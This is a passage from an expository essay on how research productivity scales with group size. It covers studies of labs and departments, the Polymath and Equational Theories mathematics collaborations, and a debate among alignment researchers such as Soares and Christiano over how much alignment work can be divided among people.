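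The direction of cause is uncertain because good groups attract more people. The grading exercise strengthens this tendency, since universities receive money according to their grades and can use it to hire. Berche and colleagues argued that if good groups simply grew bigger, quality would keep rising with size instead of levelling off. The levelling off is some evidence for their model, but it could also occur because large departments can hire easily without being better than their rivals.

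### Why the studies of groups differ

The three studies seem to disagree, but they compare different things.

| Study | Group | Measure | Output per person as groups grow | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | One head and their staff | Papers | Falls | Rises by about 1.9 papers per person |
| Abramo and colleagues | A university's staff in one field | Adjusted citations | No clear change in most fields | Roughly proportional to size |
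| Kenna and Berche | Staff a university submits in one subject | Grades from expert panels | Rises, then levels off | Rises faster than size, then roughly in proportion |

The British and Italian results can both be true. If a university doubles its organic chemists by adding laboratories like its existing ones, it also doubles the number of laboratory heads, and output per person stays the same. If it enlarges one laboratory instead, that laboratory still has only one head, and output per person falls.

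The findings of Abramo and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Kenna and Berche, because both studies compared universities. In Italy, the government set salaries by rank and seniority and allocated most university funding without competition, so a good group could not easily expand by attracting staff and money. If success leads to growth in Britain but much less so in Italy, a link between size and quality would appear mainly in the British data. The Italian study also simply divided groups into small and large, which could hide an effect confined to very small groups and explain part of the difference.

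None of the three studies found that adding people reduced total output. However, their groups consisted mostly of people working on separate projects. A laboratory with ten students may be running ten projects at once, whereas Brooks's law concerns people who join a single project and have to fit their parts together.

### Estimating λ for a whole field

Economists usually estimate the returns exponent λ from data on countries, industries or firms over time. They take a measure of new knowledge, such as patents, and fit it to the number of researchers or the amount of research spending (*L*) and to a measure of existing knowledge (*A*). In logarithms, the Jones model introduced earlier becomes

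log(new knowledge) = constant + λ log *L* + (1 − β) log *A*.

An estimate of λ below 1 suggests that researchers are stepping on one another's toes, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined earlier estimates because they varied so much that the magnitude was difficult to judge. Estimates from smaller units cannot resolve this uncertainty, because the exponent of 0.57 for British laboratories mostly reflects each laboratory having one head, and the values of 0.66 to 0.80 implied by Gote and colleagues' data are for software teams.

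The choice of data alone can change the estimate of λ. When a government suddenly spends more on research, part of the money may go to higher salaries for existing scientists. Spending then rises faster than the amount of research, which makes the estimate too low. If scientists move into a field because it has started to produce discoveries, the estimate will be too high.

If growth has been steady, even perfect data cannot separate λ from β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year while technology improves by a constant 1% a year. In the model, this requires 4λ to equal β. Many pairs of values satisfy that condition and fit the history equally well, but they imply very different effects from hiring more researchers.

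| λ | β | Immediate rise in the rate of progress if the number of researchers doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 19% |

In the first row, researchers never get in one another's way, but each improvement makes the next so much harder that progress does not accelerate. In the last row, the difficulty of finding ideas rises more slowly, and crowding explains most of the shortfall in progress. To distinguish these explanations, economists need a sudden change in the number of researchers that is unrelated to how promising the field is. Crowding would limit the gain at once, whereas harder ideas would slow progress only as discoveries accumulated.

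Economists have also tried to estimate the effect of existing knowledge directly. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, combined those estimates and found an average of about 0.8, which means that 10% more existing knowledge raises the output of new knowledge by about 8%. This average is useful only if the original studies separated the effect of existing knowledge from the effect of adding researchers, because a study that overstates one will tend to understate the other.

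Even a reliable estimate of λ would combine the losses from duplicated work with the time spent communicating. Two laboratories that never talk may run the same experiment, while exchanging plans to avoid this takes time. Either way, two laboratories make less than twice the progress of one, and λ reflects only the combined loss. A funder would need to know which loss was larger before deciding whether to pay for more coordination or less. λ can also fall because newcomers to a growing field are less able than those already there, or because they have to share scarce equipment.

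A λ below 1 is compatible with constant returns in Italian universities, because studies of laboratories and departments tend to miss duplication between groups. If two universities publish the same result at about the same time, each may collect citations for it and look productive, even though the second paper may add almost nothing to the field. This duplication is likely to matter most when many groups are working on the same problem.

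### Citations and progress on one problem

Citations are a particularly weak measure of progress on a single hard problem. Berche and colleagues compared the citation scores of British physics groups with the grades expert panels gave them. The correlation was 0.96 for a group's total strength but only 0.48 for quality per person. The totals agreed mostly because both are multiplied by the number of staff. In the six other subjects they examined, the correlation for quality per person never exceeded 0.60.

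The group used a related citation measure to predict how departments would move in the next national ranking. The correlation between predicted and actual movements was 0.26 for physics, 0.05 for chemistry and −0.15 for biology. Expert panels also make mistakes, but a measure that matches their judgements this weakly is a poor basis for deciding how many people a project needs.

Researchers in a field trying to solve one problem have further reasons to distrust citations. A popular approach can collect thousands of citations even if it turns out to be a dead end, and a short paper that rules it out may receive few even if it saves other researchers years of work. If Lin and her co-authors are right that small teams need a decade or more to receive credit, the citations will come too late for anyone who must allocate staff within a few years.

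There is also little evidence about what happens when a funder changes the size of a team, because scientists chose their own collaborators in nearly all these data. A comparison by Wu and colleagues suggests that funding small teams may not be enough to get the disruptive work associated with them. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged major government funders, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. The funders may have preferred safe proposals, or the teams may have felt bound to the plans they had submitted.

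The link between small teams and disruption was also absent in some disciplines, including engineering and computer science. Researchers in these fields publish much of their work at conferences, and the database of papers that Wu and colleagues used covered only journals.

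## Large collaborations in mathematics

Mathematicians can judge progress on a single problem without citations, because they can usually agree on whether a proof solves it. Two projects have invited anyone on the internet to join in mathematical research, and both left a public record of who did what. Polymath started in 2009 with a long discussion of one hard problem. In 2024, the Equational Theories Project set out to answer 22 million small questions, using a computer program to check the answers.

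### Gowers's proposal

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, knew that large groups could share work that splits naturally, such as the search for large prime numbers. In January 2009 he asked on his blog whether a large group could also solve a problem that does not split into many subtasks, or whether one to three people would always do better. Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing then writing a book on the future of science, had helped prompt the proposal with an essay on doing science online. Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* quotes Gowers's proposal at length.

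Gowers gave two reasons to expect that more people would help. Solving a problem sometimes takes luck, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who gets lucky. If each person independently has a 2% chance of finding the key idea in a month, there is a 42% chance that at least one of 27 people will find it, though the gain is smaller if they all try the same things. People also know different things, so someone may see at once that a proposed step is false when a person working alone would have taken weeks to find out.

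In his ground rules, Gowers asked for short comments and welcomed half-formed ideas. Participants were not to go away and work on something for two weeks unless the others agreed. This was almost the reverse of Brooks's surgical team, in which one person does the central thinking. Gowers hoped the group would solve the problem without any member having to think very hard.

The first problem concerned the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which Science News' *Mathematics by collaboration* explains using high-dimensional tic-tac-toe. On an ordinary board, a player can fill six of the nine squares without completing a line, by leaving one diagonal empty. The theorem implies that on a board with enough dimensions, even a player who fills only 1% of the cells must complete a line.

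Mathematicians had already proved the theorem with advanced methods from another field. Gowers wanted either a combinatorial proof of a special case, one that would work more directly with the arrangement of the cells, or an explanation of why his approach would fail. Participants therefore knew the theorem was true, but not whether they could prove it this way.

The Polymath project succeeded, and Gowers announced the result on 10 March. Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009) reprints figures from an article by Gowers and Nielsen showing that 27 people had written about 800 comments, or 170,000 words, in 37 days. Writing up the proof took longer. Nobody knows how long Gowers and one or two colleagues would have needed, so the result shows that an open group can solve such a problem, but not that it is faster than a small team.

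### Following the conversation

Polymath was larger than most mathematical collaborations, but smaller than Gowers had hoped. *Polymath*, a March 2009 blog post, quotes him as saying that the contributors had "settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) put the core group at six people and considered this a disappointment.

In *The polymath project*, Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) also found that a few people wrote most of the comments. However, nearly everyone contributed something that influenced the solution. This supports Gowers's second reason, because an occasional visitor can supply a fact that the regulars lack. It also means a participant's share of the comments is a poor guide to their value.

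Participants wrote about 4,600 words a day, and keeping up was hard because anyone who wanted to follow the whole argument had to read them all. If ten times as many people had written at the same rate, each would have had to read 46,000 words a day. When everyone reads everything, total reading time grows with the square of the group's size, like the number of pairs in Brooks's argument.

Nielsen cited Brooks's law in *On scaling up the Polymath project*, arguing that beyond some size, people spend their time following the conversation instead of working on the problem. He guessed that Polymath was close to that limit, and already past it for some people who would have liked to join. He had no measurements of how people spent their time, and he thought the project's speed might also have limited its size, since open-source communities usually take much longer to grow.

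Newcomers had the most to read. One participant complained that it was "awfully tough to keep up with a certain pair of powerhouses", meaning Gowers and Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA. Gowers concluded that people needed to understand the big picture to make even a small contribution. Nielsen pointed out that a newcomer to an open-source software project can read the current code without reading the discussions behind it, and can start with a small bug from a public list. Polymath had no equivalent of the current code. Cranshaw and Kittur, who also studied interactions between newcomers and established members, thought the project had to overcome difficulties before it could grow.

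*[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions* (Barany, 2010) describes how participants tried to make the discussion easier to follow by numbering comments, splitting the discussion between two blogs, holding polls on how to organise it and moving background material to a wiki. Barany found that these efforts took a strikingly large amount of thought and energy. Gowers and Tao did much of the work of picking out promising ideas, so two of the most productive mathematicians also did much of the communication work.

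This job would have been hard to hand to someone less expert. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues tested whether graduate students in applied mathematics could recognise the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The students did about as well as a computer program that used features such as the comments' wording, and the researchers considered the task difficult. A newcomer who skips most of a discussion may therefore miss important comments.

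### Later Polymath projects

Gowers and others later organised more Polymath projects, with mixed results. Polymath5 worked on the Erdős discrepancy problem but did not solve it. Tao completed a proof by himself years later, in 2015, and according to Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Doing maths on the internet*, the group's work contributed to it.

Barany thought the success of later projects depended on whether organisers and contributors stayed involved. Tao put more weight on the type of problem. In *Strength in numbers* (2014), he said that the approach works best when people can work on parts of a problem independently and known techniques can solve many of those parts. Projects that seemed to need "a genuinely new idea" had not been very successful. Both explanations could be true, since people are more likely to leave when a project makes no progress. But Gowers had set out to test the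 method on problems that do not split into parts, and five years later Tao was recommending it mainly for divisible ones.

Kloumann and colleagues compared the research projects with "mini-polymaths", in which people used the same kind of online discussion to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Every mini-polymath solved its problem. In the research projects, a smaller group did more of the work. This suggests that hard research is more difficult to divide among many people, but the research projects also lasted much longer, which gave casual participants more time to drop out.

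The method's early success may also have depended on its novelty. Niki Kittur told Inverse's *Dream Teams* that Polymath had been "a bit of a perfect storm", because it started when people were experimenting with new ways to collaborate online.

### Twenty-two million questions

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's mathematics and organisation.

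The project studied operations that combine two elements of a set into one, as addition does with numbers. Mathematicians call a set with such an operation a magma. A law is an equation that holds whichever elements replace its letters. Under the commutative law, *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*, where ◇ stands for the operation, the order of the elements does not matter. Under the constant law, *x* ◇ *y* = *z* ◇ *w*, every combination gives the same result.

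One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. The constant law implies the commutative law, because if all results are equal, *x* ◇ *y* must equal *y* ◇ *x*. The commutative law does not imply the constant law. Ordinary addition is a counterexample, since it is commutative but 1 + 1 and 1 + 2 give different results, and one counterexample is enough to refute an implication.

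The project covered the 4,694 laws in which the operation appears at most four times. Pairing each with the 4,693 others gives 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions. People can answer these in any order, so many can work at once.

Settling one implication can also settle others. If law A implies law B, and B implies C, then A implies C. About 8.2 million of the implications turned out to be true, but contributors had to prove only 10,657 directly. A single magma can refute thousands of implications. By testing every magma with up to four elements, a computer found 524 that together refuted about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. The search took 165 hours of processor time.

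### Accepting work from strangers

Bolan and colleagues observed that mathematicians normally collaborate in groups of fewer than ten, who often know one another and check each other's work. Such checking becomes difficult in larger groups, because members know each other less well and produce too much material. Their project had more than fifty contributors from different countries and professions, some without graduate training in mathematics.

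The collaborators used Lean, a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, so nobody had to trust a stranger's reasoning or spend days looking for an error in it. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step of a proof and rejects any invalid one, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether it came from unreliable software.

Other software handled much of the coordination:

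1. An organiser posted a task on GitHub, often after a discussion in the project's chat forum.
2. A contributor claimed it by leaving a comment. The software allowed only one claim at a time, which reduced duplication.
3. The contributor worked on the task and submitted the result, or gave the task up so that someone else could claim it.
4. The software checked the submission with Lean, and a person reviewed it before adding it to the project.

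In an earlier project that used Lean, Tao had kept the list of claims by hand, which took a lot of time. The table compares the new arrangement with the first Polymath project.

| | Polymath (2009) | Equational Theories Project (2024–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One new proof | 22 million yes-or-no questions |
| Contributors | 27 | More than 50 |
| Time | 37 days | About seven months |
| What a newcomer had to follow | Much of the discussion | One technique and a few definitions |
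| Who or what checked proofs | Other participants | Lean |
| How people avoided duplication | They announced plans in the discussion | Software recorded who had claimed each task |

The organisers specified the questions and automated the checks, which removed two of the main reasons for contributors to follow each other's work. This probably saved a lot of time, but nobody measured how many hours people spent communicating in either project. Contributors to the second project still used the chat forum to discuss specific problems and the design of tools.

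The project also had only about twice as many people as Polymath, so it does not show that hundreds of mathematicians could work together in this way. The number of questions was far larger, but computers answered most of them. Contributors had hoped that language models would write many of the proofs, but found that older theorem-proving programs worked better than the models publicly available at the time.

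### The last 362 questions

By 16 October 2024, only 362 of the 22 million questions were still open, less than 0.002% of the total. The project reached its main goal almost six months later, on 14 April 2025, so at least four-fifths of the time it took came after 16 October.

About two dozen false implications needed their own delicate constructions. The hardest took several months to refute and then formalise, which means writing the proof so that Lean can check it. Several contributors worked on the final version, which is more than 4,000 lines long.

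Estimating the divisible share in Amdahl's law from the number of independent questions would have been far too optimistic. The questions differed enormously in difficulty, and adding people who could solve only the easy ones would not have brought the finish much closer. The last six months were not all indivisible work, however. Contributors could attack several hard questions at once, they spent some of the time formalising answers they had already found, and activity slowed towards the end.

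As a secondary goal, contributors wanted to know which implications hold for finite magmas. When the project published its paper in December 2025, they had settled all of these except one and its mirror image, which must have the same answer. They suspect that the implication is false, but most of their techniques cannot produce a counterexample.

### What the maintainers still had to do

A few organisers and maintainers did work that others could not easily share. They created tasks, welcomed newcomers, reviewed code, fixed the automation and helped people who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the leader and senior researchers of a large experiment, who need to understand the whole project but spend most of their time managing other people's tasks.

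Their most important job was to check that the formal statements meant what people intended, because Lean can verify only that a proof establishes the statement as written. Contributors had a similar problem with the theorem-proving programs they used alongside Lean. They sometimes mistyped the scope of a phrase such as "for all *x*", and the program then proved something different from what they wanted. Such mistakes led to false solutions to the one finite question that is still open.

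The project started with too few maintainers, which hampered reviews and led to design choices that were hard to undo. For example, contributors developed a theory of free magmas before they realised that Lean's main mathematical library already included the concept. By then they thought it was not worth rewriting their code. The software prevented two people from claiming the same task, but it could not detect work already done outside the project. Bolan and colleagues recommend setting up a team of maintainers before inviting contributors.

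A few people also had to put the problem into this form before a crowd could help much. The idea came from a July 2023 question on MathOverflow, a website for mathematicians, about whether any law lies between the associative law and the constant law. More than a year later, Tao launched a project that turned this one question into 22 million by comparing thousands of laws in every possible pair.

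### Problems without a known test

The project had fixed questions and a fixed test of success, but the organisers did not know in advance how to answer the questions. Teams that formalise an existing proof usually start with a plan that breaks it into steps, but here most of the proofs did not exist yet. Contributors had to invent or import methods as they went, and one important technique came from somebody who joined later.

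A problem without a known test is harder to prepare because somebody has to decide what would count as an answer. This can be difficult even for mathematicians who start from a finished proof. When Tao and others formalised a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, they spent much of the first few days deciding how to express entropy, one of the proof's central concepts, in Lean.

The Equational Theories Project also had aims whose success Lean could not check. One was to find unusually interesting laws. Contributors discovered a new family of structures, the weak central groupoids. In every finite example they found, the number of elements was either a perfect square or twice a perfect square, but nobody has proved that this always holds. The list of answers helped people notice the pattern, but they had to judge for themselves whether it was worth studying. The participants also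 aimed to build a reliable benchmark for theorem-proving programs, but did not succeed because they lacked the expertise.

A fixed test can also draw attention away from useful work. Contributors developed an elaborate theory of one law before anyone found finite counterexamples that answered the same questions. Bolan and colleagues noted that they would not have found the theory if the counterexamples had come first, and that using automated provers so early may have kept them from finding other interesting proofs. Lean could verify either kind of answer, and both reduced the project's count of open questions equally, regardless of which taught people more.

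A small group can still prepare part of an open-ended problem in this way, by choosing definitions and writing testable questions for many others to answer. The group then has to keep checking whether the questions capture the original problem, since the software cannot do that. If a team studying honesty in language models chose the wrong definition of honesty, for example, an automatic checker would still accept the answers.

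## Alignment research and the dispute over dividing it

The Equational Theories Project could use more than fifty people because a few of them had first turned a vague question into millions of precise ones. Alignment researchers disagree about how long the same preparation will take in their field and whether they have to finish it. In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, expressed a pessimistic view in numbers.

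Some researchers justify making AI more capable by saying that their work helps alignment even more. Soares replied that such work uses up time, and that time is scarcer than people in alignment research.

### A job that takes 25 years at any headcount

In Soares's simplified model, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Of the 1,000 person-years, 900 are made up of pieces that each take one person five years, and different people can work on different pieces at the same time. The other 100 are made up of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years.

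The 900 person-years divide into 180 pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The four long pieces need only four people but still take 25 years. The table shows how long the whole job takes if nobody wastes any time.

| Researchers | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 200 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 25 |

Doubling the staff halves the time, up to a limit of 40 people. With 40, four people take the long pieces and each of the others does five short ones in a row. Adding a forty-first person does not make the project finish any sooner.

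The indivisible tenth of the work consists of four long pieces that can run side by side. The finish date depends on the longest chain of steps, which is 2.5% of the work, so the speed-up is limited to fortyfold. Applying Amdahl's law to the whole tenth would give a limit of tenfold, or a century of work, because it would treat the four pieces as one chain. A funder would therefore learn little from an estimate of how much alignment research is serial without an estimate of how many separate chains it forms.

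Soares used the model to show how losing time can keep researchers from finishing. If AGI is 26 years away, they have barely enough time. Work that brought AGI two years closer would leave them too little time, even if it also completed all 900 divisible person-years.

This claim concerns only indivisible work. The model leaves out time spent in meetings or training newcomers. Soares also tolerated waste. He thought a more realistic way to complete the 900 person-years of work was for 1,800 people to work for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. That would take 18,000 person-years, twenty times what the work requires, without changing the finish date. Studies showing that output per person falls in larger groups therefore neither support nor weaken his argument. The model also doesn't imply Brooks's law, because adding people never delays the job.

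The numbers are assumptions. Soares called this a toy model and said his real view was more complicated, though he thought even 25 years was fast for the kind of work he had in mind.

### Why conceptual work might take so long

One of the two delays Soares had in mind is the time a person needs to rebuild a set of concepts. He doubted that anyone could produce something like Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without withdrawing for several years to think.

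The other delay comes from learning the wrong concepts. Soares thought that technical fields often form around subtly mistaken ideas. A new generation learns enough from those ideas to see the problem clearly while still young enough to find another approach. He saw this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. He argued that if alignment has to go through three such rounds, it will not complete them in five years, however large the field becomes.

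People who discussed Soares's argument suggested supporting a single researcher with staff to take over chores and experts to answer technical questions on demand, like the assistants in Brooks's surgical team. Soares guessed that such support could make a leading researcher about twice as fast. That would shorten a 25-year piece of work to twelve and a half years, but he expected to have only a handful of years, with luck, once early forms of AGI exist. Assistants would help less with the change of generations, because newcomers have to learn the old framework themselves before they can see past it.

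Soares thought that observing AI systems was much easier to divide among researchers. In his clearest example, many people study one artificial mind with tools that reveal what it is thinking. As a rule of thumb, he thought that work close to the behaviour of existing systems divides well, while work that requires a good theoretical framework does not. He placed much current alignment work somewhere in between.

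This claim rests on one person's reading of history. Soares did not count how often important ideas came from long solitary work, and relativity may be a misleading example because people remember it as the achievement of one man. One critic had the impression that mathematicians greatly helped both Einstein and Grothendieck. People who cite the Apollo programme to show that large teams can solve hard problems also choose their examples selectively. Project Orion, an attempt to build a nuclear-powered spacecraft, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project also took a lot of effort, but neither achieved its aim.

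A fairer test would start with a list of important discoveries chosen for some other purpose. Historians could then record how many people worked on each discovery and which steps had to wait for others. They would still have to judge whether more people would have shortened any of the steps.

### Whether the theory has to come first

Critics pointed out that Soares drew his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics. They argued that engineering work is much easier to divide, as rapid wartime progress in technology suggests. The reply was that engineers can help in large numbers only once someone has invented a framework.

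This reply assumes that engineers need the framework. They might instead develop methods that work for AI systems within a certain range of ability, even if nobody can fully explain why. Researchers could then use those systems to help develop methods for the next, more capable ones. This would succeed only if the methods stayed ahead of the systems, which might require developers to delay more capable systems.

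This kind of work is also sequential, because nobody can test a method on a system that does not exist yet. But the steps are short, and their length depends on how often developers produce a more capable system. Extra alignment researchers can test more methods at each step but cannot make the next system arrive sooner. Faster AI development shortens the whole sequence but leaves researchers less time at each step to find out what went wrong.

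Nuclear engineers learned in roughly this way. Thousands of people worked for years, using data from earlier reactors and their meltdowns, to reach designs that were mostly safe. The comparison supports the case for a craft of alignment only if early failures are small enough to learn from.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is an example of research that is hard to classify as serial or divisible. Many people can examine different parts of a network at once, but somebody first has to find a good way to interpret that type of network. The work also depends on which networks exist. According to one participant in the debate, people cannot understand the features that small networks learn from handwritten digits, but can understand most of those that larger networks learn from photographs. If so, a bigger interpretability team with only the small networks to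 study would not have learned much more.

Theorists can also learn from experiments which questions are worth years of work. If they do, a funder who neglects divisible work to protect serial work may fund long serial projects that produce nothing useful. The Soares model leaves this out because it assumes that everyone knows from the start which four long pieces matter.

### Whether researchers with different ideas add up

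Soares also argued that the leading alignment researchers do not "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, someone with the skill and vision to lead research usually sets off in a new direction rather than speeding up the people already there. He named five such researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Paul Christiano, known for his work on training AI systems with human feedback.

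Soares had tried several ways of getting people like this to pursue the same direction, and none had worked. He thought it was healthy for a young field to explore widely, but he worried about the time it would take. If every direction takes exactly 30 years to produce a solution, the first solution comes 30 years after the first person starts, no matter how many others join.

Critics objected to the fixed 30 years. Nobody knows in advance how long a direction will take, and a field that pursues many only has to wait for the fastest. Suppose each direction has the same chance of succeeding in any given year, and takes 30 years on average. If *n* researchers each start an independent direction at the same time, the expected wait for the first success is 30/*n* years, the same time they would need to finish one 30-year direction if they could divide the work perfectly.

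However, this assumes that a direction can succeed on its first day. A more plausible version adds a minimum of *m* years during which no direction can succeed. The expected wait is then

*m* + (30 − *m*)/*n* years.

The table compares the three assumptions, using a minimum of ten years for the last.

| Independent directions | Exactly 30 years each | Average of 30 years, no minimum | Average of 30 years, minimum of 10 |
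|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 12 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 10.2 |

With a minimum of ten years, most of the benefit comes from the first few directions. Five directions save sixteen years, while going from ten to a hundred saves less than two. The value of adding directions therefore depends heavily on the minimum, which nobody knows.

The directions also have to be independent. Ten researchers who share a mistaken idea may all fail for the same reason, so they improve the odds of success less than ten independent attempts would. This is a serious problem if Soares is right that the first generation often cannot see the approach that will work. But researchers help each other a little even when they never collaborate, because someone who enters the field later can read why earlier attempts failed and avoid repeating them.

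Soares's failure to get researchers to stack may also partly reflect how few there were. One researcher with experience in academia guessed that two competent people have between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 200 chance of approaching a new problem similarly and working well together. Ten people form 45 pairs, so at those odds they have a 4% to 20% chance of including at least one good match. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, which would include about 5 to 25 good matches. These figures rest on a guess, but they show how a larger field could stack better than a small one. Brooks counted the number of pairs as a drawback of larger groups, but here it helps, provided the right people can find each other.

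The same researcher suggested forming a hundred or a thousand teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, and expecting perhaps 1% of them to succeed. If the teams' chances are independent, a hundred teams (400 skilled people) have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 teams (1,200 people) have a 95% chance. The managers matter because good researchers are not necessarily good at getting others to work together, which may also help explain why Soares's attempts failed.

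### Christiano's trade of time for people

Christiano put a lower value on time than Soares did. In an interview from his time as a researcher at OpenAI (Wiblin and Harris 2019, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*), he said that speeding up all AI work would make little difference to alignment, because it would mostly bring everything forward together.

Christiano imagined a world with twice as many people in machine learning, half of whom cared about AI's long-term effects. He thought this would be a good trade, though it would leave less time to think about alignment, because he expected a field with many such people to deal with problems better as they came up. His argument did not rely on alignment research dividing well. In Soares's model the same trade could be disastrous, because the extra people could not shorten the long pieces of research.

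Christiano was more specific about where to add researchers. He wanted anyone with an aptitude for conceptual work to try it, but said it was hard to spend money on. He was keen to have more people run experiments on human reasoning, and OpenAI had just hired two people to do this. He thought building and testing machine-learning systems could use money and institutional effort as well as more people. This ordering resembles Soares's rule of thumb, although Christiano was discussing what each kind of work could use, not how fast it could progress.

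The experiments on human reasoning concern a question close to the one in dispute. Christiano worked on a method called amplification, which relies on people being able to break a hard question into slightly easier ones. If people could do this for nearly any question, somebody might be able to break up Soares's 25-year pieces. Christiano described this possibility as a hope that the experiments would test. But success with questions that take a person an hour would be weak evidence about questions that took Einstein years.

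Christiano also saw ways to succeed without a complete theory. Researchers might try many methods on real systems, stress-test the results and keep what worked. Even if they had no theory and trial and error failed badly, he thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that things would go well, mainly because people would recognise the danger and deploy AI more cautiously. If he was right, the conceptual work Soares described would help, but people might survive without it.

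Christiano's own change of mind partly supports Soares. Christiano said he had reasoned incorrectly about many things six years earlier, when he believed that an AI system must understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He later came to think that it mainly has to respect people's short-term wishes well enough for them to keep correcting its course. That shift took years, and he probably could not have achieved it by hiring more people. But it also made the remaining problem smaller, so a new concept can shorten a sequence of work as well as add a step to it.

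The interview contains a small counterexample to the claim that researchers do not stack. Some people at OpenAI worked on amplification and others on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges which is right. Over time the two groups started running similar experiments. Christiano also felt that the gap between OpenAI and DeepMind's long-term safety researchers had narrowed, making communication easier. The researchers already had theoretical reasons to think amplification and debate were closely related, so the convergence does not show that more distant approaches will merge. No one measured whether it made the work faster.

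Christiano has since become more worried about the time left. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports that he expects AI capabilities to improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research. If he is right and Soares is right about the 25 years, human researchers will not finish in time, however many there are.

### Work that is hard to judge

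In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the field in a similar way, but he does so to ask how well people can evaluate each kind of work. He thinks empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, though it is harder to judge than a task with a numerical score. People often have little way to check conceptual research except by thinking about it, which he considers a weak test. He notes that researchers still disagree about which existing alignment work is good.

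Work that is hard to judge may still be easy to divide. A hundred people could each propose a definition of honesty for language models without waiting for the others. But the result would still depend on a few judges, who would have to choose between the definitions. If an expert needed a week to assess each one, assessing all hundred would take one expert about two years.

Adding judges would speed up evaluation only if they agreed. The proof assistant Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but two respected alignment researchers can read the same theoretical paper and disagree about whether it is progress. They may then have to discuss it at length or wait until somebody builds on it.

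Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader may trust a colleague's argument partly because the colleague has a good record and is clearly trying to get it right. People in a small group know this about one another, but in a field that grows quickly, many researchers are strangers. Readers then have to check each argument more carefully, and conceptual arguments are the hardest to check. Growth would therefore add to the work of checking mainly in conceptual research, though nobody in these debates has measured by how much.

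Empirical research might make conceptual work easier to judge. Carlsmith proposes doing a large amount of empirical research on how to evaluate AI and its output, then using the results to help with conceptual work. He is mainly thinking of research done by AI systems, but people could do some of it too. If this worked, adding people to the divisible part of the field would shorten the indivisible part. Soares's model rules this out because it gives the long pieces a fixed length.

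### Mentoring as ramp-up cost

Newcomers to alignment research need experienced people to guide them, and the field has few. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older source, counted about 300 alignment researchers in the world, compared with perhaps 100,000 people making AI more capable. OpenAI's scalable alignment team, which worked on methods meant to remain effective as AI systems improve, had about seven members.

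A count of the whole field also overstates how many people could mentor someone on its hardest problem. *PSA*, a post by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment, points out that few in the AI safety community work directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while many others hope to contribute indirectly. The post acknowledges that the line between direct and indirect work is debatable.

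A shortage of mentors limits how fast a field can grow, even with unlimited money. Suppose a field has 300 researchers, of whom 60 can mentor, and each mentor trains two newcomers a year. If newcomers need five years before they can mentor, the field gains 120 people a year for the first five years and reaches 900. Growth can speed up only after the first newcomers become mentors. A funder who wants many more experienced researchers in five years therefore has to start paying for training now.

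Organisations can leave some of the training of new researchers to other employers. In the 2019 interview, Robert Wiblin observed that an alignment team can grow only so fast, even when good people want to join. He suggested that people who could not yet get an alignment job work in general machine learning to build relevant skills, then switch later. Christiano broadly agreed. Some people never switch, however. Wiblin warned that people tend to stay where they are and persuade themselves that their current work is useful.

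This route probably suits empirical work better. A machine-learning engineer already knows how to train and test models, and mainly has to learn which experiments matter for alignment. A theorist cannot learn the foundations of alignment in an ordinary engineering job. These claims are conjecture, because neither Wiblin and Harris nor Soares gives figures for how long newcomers take to become useful.

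Mentoring can delay a project's finish if the mentors are doing the longest pieces of work. Someone who spends a fifth of their time mentoring will take a little over 31 years to finish a 25-year piece. But a trained assistant may speed up the remaining work. Suppose a researcher spends half their time for two years training an assistant, and so loses one year of work. The table shows how much faster the researcher must then work to finish on the original date.

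| Years of work left when training starts | Speed-up needed after training |
|---|---|
| 25 | 4% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 3 | 100% |

At the start of a 25-year piece of work, almost any useful assistant is worth training. With three years left, an assistant would have to double the researcher's speed to be worth training, which is about the most that Soares thought support could achieve. With less time than that, training an assistant would probably delay the work. Brooks's law is most likely to hold in alignment research at this stage, because nobody else can make up for the mentor's lost time, as they could in divisible work by taking over some of the mentor's tasks.

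### Reading each other's work and repeating it

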